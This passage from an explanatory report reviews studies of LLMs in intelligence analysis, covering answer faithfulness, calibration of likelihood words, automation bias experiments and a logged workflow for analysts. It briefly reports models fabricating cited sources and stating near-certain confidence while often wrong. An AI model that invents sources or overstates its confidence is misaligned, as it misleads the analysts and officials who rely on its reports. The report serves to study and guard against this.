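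Giving the model the right documents helps, but it doesn't solve the problem. Solopova, Havlytskyi and colleagues (2026), in *GeopoliticalQA*, built a benchmark from 415 public reports on conflicts, sanctions, cyber threats and similar subjects. They gave six open-weight models the relevant passages for 250 questions, and had GPT-5.4 grade the answers. For the best model, Llama-3.3-70B, these shares of answers were flawed:

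| Type of question | Flawed answers |
|---|---|
| Factual | 28% |
| Comparative | 38% |
| Inferential | 47% |
| Risk-oriented | 70% |

"Flawed" includes minor faults. About 9 percent of answers were seriously unfaithful to the passages, with unsupported facts or figures. The 70 percent figure is also uncertain, because risk-oriented questions made up about 4 percent of the benchmark, which suggests only ten or eleven in the sample. Llama-3.3-70B is well behind the current leading models, which Solopova and colleagues did not test as readers. Still, the model did worst where it had to go beyond what the passage stated, and that pattern is plausible and matters to analysts.

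A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to which of its answers are false. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that leading models routinely reported 90 to 100 percent confidence but were right far less often. None declined to answer any question, but the test gave no credit for declining.

### What models mean by "likely"

A model may also choose the likelihood word itself, and its "likely" may stand for a different probability than the reader's. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared the probabilities that GPT-4 and 123 people assigned to 17 phrases. They differed significantly for 12 of the phrases. The medians were 15 percentage points apart for "likely" and the same for "almost certain".

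Newer models come closer to how people interpret these phrases. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to assign probabilities to 11 phrases. On average, the models ranked the phrases in the same order as people do but gave most of them somewhat higher probabilities. The largest difference was for "possible", at about 51 percent for the models and 37 percent for people. If a model writes that an attack is "unlikely", a human reader may therefore assume a lower probability than the model would assign.

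Petridis and colleagues also had each model turn a number into a phrase and then, in a separate query, turn the phrase back into a number. The two numbers differed by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 15 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. Four of the smaller models had a larger average error than the 25 points that would result from always answering 50. Even an error of 4.5 points is wider than the "almost certain" band.

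Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, recalibrate the words directly by fitting a number to each phrase, based on how often a model's answers were right when it used that phrase. An agency could do this with old drafts that express confidence only in words. For new work, it is simpler to ask the model for a number, correct it, and let the analyst pick the term from ICD 203's scale.

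### Wording the judgment

Existing directives already settle part of what an analyst should do when a model has contributed to a judgment. The rest is inference from the evidence on calibration and hallucination:

| Practice | Basis |
|---|---|
| Take the likelihood term from ICD 203's scale, and put the confidence level in a separate sentence | Existing rule |
| Base the confidence level on evidence and reasoning | Existing rule |
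| Correct the model's probability before choosing a term | Inference |
| Don't take the confidence level from the model | Inference |
| Don't raise confidence because the prose is fluent or repeated runs agree | Inference |
| Open the source behind every cited fact | Existing standard of traceability; checking each one is an inference |

LLMs will readily supply a confidence level for a judgment, but how well a model's rating of its own forecast tracks accuracy seems to vary. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, forecasts with higher self-rated confidence were clearly better. The model's favored result came true 73 percent of the time in the highest-confidence group and 50 percent in the lowest. But Dai and colleagues found little relation between self-rated confidence and accuracy on the Metaculus and Polymarket questions.

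In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models sets of 100 simulated risk estimates and asked for one phrase for how likely the event was and another for how certain the prediction was. A score of 1 meant that a model used the full range of phrases and that their order matched the order of the underlying numbers. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for certainty, or 0.57 with a different measure of spread. All the models defaulted to middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", much as US agencies have tended to do with "moderate".

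Even a model that scored perfectly on that test would be measuring a statistical property, how tightly a set of estimates clusters, whereas an ICD 203 confidence level depends on such things as whether the source had access to the launch site. A long, well-calibrated record justifies more trust in the system's corrected number. But readers look to the confidence sentence to learn whether the single report behind this judgment was a plant, and the record can't show that.

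Agreement between repeated runs is weak support for a similar reason. In Andrews and Sarkar's test, GPT-OSS-120B gave identical answers in all five runs 95 percent of the time, so a fifth run rarely added anything. Averaging can still remove some noise. Dai and colleagues improved Qwen3-32B's Brier score from 0.158 to 0.143 by averaging ten runs. This is a reason to average before correcting the number, provided that the numbers in the log are also averages. But averaging adds no new information about country A, and even different models tend to share their errors.

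Fluent prose is no reason for higher confidence either, since a model can write as smoothly about an invented report as about a real one. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, written by a US Air Force intelligence office, warns that an LLM may fabricate its sources entirely, and treats compliance with ICD 203 as an open research question. Besides checking that a cited document exists, the analyst has to find the passage and confirm that it supports the sentence, because the GeopoliticalQA models made errors even when given the right passages.

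Suppose, then, that a model drafts the following:

> Country A will almost certainly test a missile by 30 June, and we have high confidence in this judgment, which three reports support.

The analyst opens the three reports. One does not exist, and another repeats the third. The model gave 96 percent, and the agency's log shows that about 72 percent of such forecasts on similar questions came true. If the model's forecast relied on the missing report, the analyst should run it again without that report before applying the correction. If the number holds, the judgment becomes:

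> Country A will likely test a missile by 30 June. We have low confidence in this judgment because it rests on one source whose access we cannot confirm. An AI system generated the initial probability, which we lowered based on the system's past accuracy.

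## Using AI advice without deferring to it

In the corrected missile judgment, the model gave its number first and the analyst then lowered it. A reader can't tell what the analyst would have written without the model, and the analyst may not know either. One risk here is automation bias, which is relying too much on a machine's advice. The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment.

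### Measuring reliance

A common measure of how far advice moves someone is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a missile test at 40 percent, sees a model's forecast of 80 percent, and settles on 70 percent. The weight given to the model's forecast is (70 − 40) / (80 − 40), or 0.75, so the analyst moved three quarters of the way to the model. A weight of 0 means the analyst ignored the advice, and 1 means the analyst adopted it. The formula gives no value when the advice matches the initial estimate.

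A weight of 0.75 cuts the analyst's squared error from 0.36 to 0.09 if the test happens, but raises it from 0.16 to 0.49 if it doesn't. Whether that weight is justified depends on the model's record relative to the analyst's. If the two were equally accurate and made independent errors, a weight of about 0.5 would be justified, and if the model had a better record, a higher weight would be.

AI advice can raise people's average accuracy even if they can't tell good advice from bad. If people answer 60 percent of questions correctly on their own and the AI answers 75 percent correctly, those who copy every answer gain 15 percentage points without catching any of its errors. To find out whether people can tell good advice from bad, a researcher has to compare their accuracy with and without the advice, separately for questions the AI gets right and questions it gets wrong. Someone who copies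 every answer scores 100 percent when the AI is right and zero when it is wrong.

### Aircraft, cadets and scripted advice

Two experiments on security tasks used scripted advice rather than an LLM. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person saw ten pictures of aircraft, each for seven or ten seconds, and decided whether the aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. A supposed teammate then usually offered a second opinion, and the person could change their answer. The researchers described the teammate as a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They randomly varied whether the advice was correct.

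People changed their answers in 23 percent of the trials with advice. When the advice came from the "AI", the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice was wrong, so these rates don't show how often people should have changed their answers.

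Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On easier trials where the AI's advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent. (The study's headline figures of 3.9 and 9.0 percent are lower because they also count trials where the advice was right.)

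The study reports almost identical rates of algorithm aversion for cadets (44.4 percent) and the public (45.1 percent), but these figures are hard to interpret. The 702 members of the public did five easier trials each, and about 45 percent of trials had AI advice, or roughly 1,580 trials. The study's total is 1,592, so it seems to include trials where the advice matched the person's first answer. Someone who identified the aircraft correctly, saw correct advice and kept their answer would then count as rejecting the advice.

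The cadets also changed their answers more often for an extensively tested adviser (8.5 percent of the time) than for one still in testing (4.6 percent), while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Military training may explain the difference, but the cadets were volunteers, took part three years after the public, and were already better at the task, getting 77 percent correct while practicing compared with the public's 52 percent. They could also compare an aircraft's tail with a guide on the spot, but an analyst can't check a forecast of a missile test that way.

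### Why a bad assistant seemed to help

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested whether LLMs help people make real forecasts. In November 2023, 991 people recruited online forecast six quantities, such as how many migrants would reach Europe by sea in December. One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Another could consult the same model instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had an older, weaker model that did not provide forecasts.

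Compared with the control group, average error was 24 percent lower with the good assistant and 28 percent lower with the bad one. This does not necessarily mean that people recognized the bad assistant's unsound advice and used only the rest.

Much of that result comes from one question, about the Bitcoin network's hash rate, a measure of its computing power. The answer was in the hundreds of millions, but many people seem to have entered something like Bitcoin's price. Users of the bad assistant gave much higher numbers after its advice, which happened to bring them closer to the truth. Without that question, the good assistant reduced average error by 41 percent and the bad one by 29 percent.

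The bad assistant lowered the average error but probably made the typical forecast worse. Again without the Bitcoin question, the median error was 0.11 with the good assistant, 0.15 in the control group and 0.28 with the bad assistant, measured in standard deviations of the control group's errors. The bad assistant probably lowered the average by saving some people from wild guesses. On the dollar–ruble exchange rate, where its own forecast was 70 percent too high, even the average error was larger with the bad assistant than in the control group.

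An analyst who follows country A is unlikely to be wrong by several orders of magnitude, so a bad assistant can help less and do just as much harm. The experiment also had no group that worked without AI, and it did not compare people's responses to good and bad advice on individual questions. It shows that people can benefit from talking to a capable model, but not that they notice when its advice is bad.

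### What happens when the model is wrong

At Google DeepMind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, did separate the two cases. Their participants judged whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Different groups saw different parts of this output, with about 72 people in each group. The results below cover the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident:

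| What people saw | Their accuracy when the AI was right | Their accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no significant change) |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly below 61.5% |

Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped most when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, people did worse than they would have alone. A verdict with a confidence score did the same harm even without the reasoning. Quotations and search results were the only form of help that improved accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotations may have been useful even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them.

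The benefit did not last once participants had more practice. Their accuracy without help rose from 75.1 to 82.7 percent across all the sentences. After that practice, the quotations made no significant difference on the difficult sentences, and the full output with a confidence score made people less accurate overall. Experienced analysts may be more like these practiced participants than like beginners. If so, they would gain little from seeing the evidence alone, but a verdict could still mislead them.

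Jain and colleagues also tried accepting the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62 percent and otherwise using the majority vote of people who had seen the quotations. This was 91.3 percent accurate, against 87.7 percent for the AI alone, though they chose the threshold using the same sentences they tested it on. An agency could likewise have analysts concentrate on the claims where a model's confidence is lowest, provided that the model tends to be more accurate when its confidence is higher.

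A model's confidence may not show when to trust its answers about deception. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found that GPT-5-mini's confidence did not indicate which of its answers were right on three sets of deception questions. On one of these sets, about hidden agendas, people scored 83.3 percent and the model 81.7 percent, a difference of one question in 60. Across all the tasks, however, people scored 19 points lower than the model. People were good at noticing social manipulation, while the model was better at spotting technical threats.

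Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, for questions on which it had low confidence. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent. It rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. The advice did no measurable harm, perhaps because people who answer only 28 percent of questions correctly have little accuracy to lose. But they tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct. Analysts may therefore not take an alternative explanation seriously even if they ask a model for one.

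### Rejecting good advice and trusting long explanations

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), Mishra, Holstein and colleagues asked 240 people with experience buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable. GPT-5.1 gave a verdict on each car, and the researchers selected the listings so that it was right exactly 75 percent of the time. People overrode correct advice in 20.8 percent of all trials and incorrect advice in 9.7 percent.

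This makes it sound as if people were worse than random at choosing what to reject. But they saw three times as much correct advice as incorrect advice:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all trials | 75% | 25% |
| Trials in which people overrode the AI, as a share of all trials | 20.8% | 9.7% |
| Share of this kind of advice that people overrode | 28% | 39% |

People were more likely to reject the model's verdict when it was wrong than when it was right, but about two thirds of their overrides still replaced a correct answer with an incorrect one. Their final accuracy was between 62 and 67 percent, depending on what they saw, and they would have done better by accepting every verdict. That would be a poor rule for an analyst who is more accurate than the model, and an agency can only find out which is more accurate by recording how often each is right.

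Some groups also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications. When the two agreed, people accepted more of the AI's correct verdicts, 80.0 percent instead of 70.8 percent, but overrode only 25.0 percent of its wrong ones instead of 37.5 percent. Disagreement made almost no difference to either rate. Agreement did not make the AI more likely to be right, because the researchers had kept its accuracy at 75 percent whether or not the two verdicts agreed. An analyst could make the same mistake by trusting a model more because it assessed satellite images and intercepted messages separately and reached the same conclusion from both.

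Explanations can also make an answer look more reliable than it is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read an LLM's explanation of its answer and estimate the chance that the answer was correct. People generally overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. They rated a right answer as more likely to be correct than a wrong one only about 60 percent of the time, while the models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer about 75 to 78 percent of the time.

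Longer explanations raised people's confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Phrases such as "I am sure" also raised their confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues considered only the explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's ratings tracked accuracy better, but their own answers did not improve. The experiment used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, which are now old, and newer models may express uncertainty better.

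### A working order for analysts

Together, these experiments suggest a sequence of steps an analyst could follow when using an LLM, but none tested the whole sequence or included working intelligence analysts.

Analysts should write down a probability and their main reasons for it before opening the model. Without that record, nobody can tell how much the model changed their judgment. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which deciding before seeing the AI's advice reduced overreliance, and Mishra and colleagues note that such methods take more effort. This step doesn't always prevent overreliance. Everyone in the aircraft experiments answered first, and some still switched to a wrong answer. Committing to an estimate could also make an analyst stubborn.

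Before asking for a forecast, the analyst can ask the model for reports that point toward a missile test and reports that point away from one. The support for this approach comes from Jain and colleagues' fact-checking task, and forecasting is harder because no quotation can settle a forecast. The analyst should also choose the questions. When Xu and colleagues had a model break deception problems into smaller questions, its questions covered the surface content, such as gardening advice, but not whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. Similarly, a model's summary of reports of launcher movements may never address whether country A staged the movements.

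**Opening the sources an LLM cites is safer than relying on its quotations.** In Jain and colleagues' experiment, the software ensured that every quotation came from the web page it cited. An ordinary LLM has no such safeguard, so an analyst who doesn't open the sources can't expect the same benefit from seeing evidence first. Checking that a report exists is routine, but whether analysts under deadline pressure would notice that an LLM had subtly misread it is untested.

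**Look at the model's forecast and log the change.** A log for the missile test might look like this:

| Stage | Analyst's estimate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before using the model | 45% | Past tests and one report of launcher movements |
| After checking the model's evidence | 55% | A shipping warning covers the likely impact area |
| After seeing the model's forecast | 60% | The forecast is 72% after correction for past overconfidence |

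The last change has a weight of advice of (60 − 55) / (72 − 55), or about 0.29. A small weight makes sense because the model's forecast probably rests partly on the same shipping warning. The analyst has already raised the estimate because of that warning, so moving all the way to 72 percent could count it twice.

Once enough events have resolved, the agency can compare the Brier scores of the three estimates. It should also separate the cases where the model's forecast was more accurate than the analyst's previous estimate from those where it was less accurate. If analysts improve a lot in the first group and get only slightly worse in the second, they are using the advice well. The agency can't tell from the log alone whether the model caused an improvement, since another hour of reading might have produced it too. To find out, it would have to withhold the model on some questions chosen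 at random.

**Tell the reader what the model did.** Agencies already have to disclose substantial AI involvement in most cases, but none of these experiments tested whether disclosure helps officials judge an intelligence product. The cadets' response to testing suggests that some readers would use information about a system's record, while the public's response suggests that others would ignore it. A bare statement that "AI assisted this analysis" gives neither group anything to use. For the missile judgment, the analyst could write:

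> We estimated the probability before consulting an AI system. It found one of our sources, which we checked, and its forecast led us to raise our estimate slightly.
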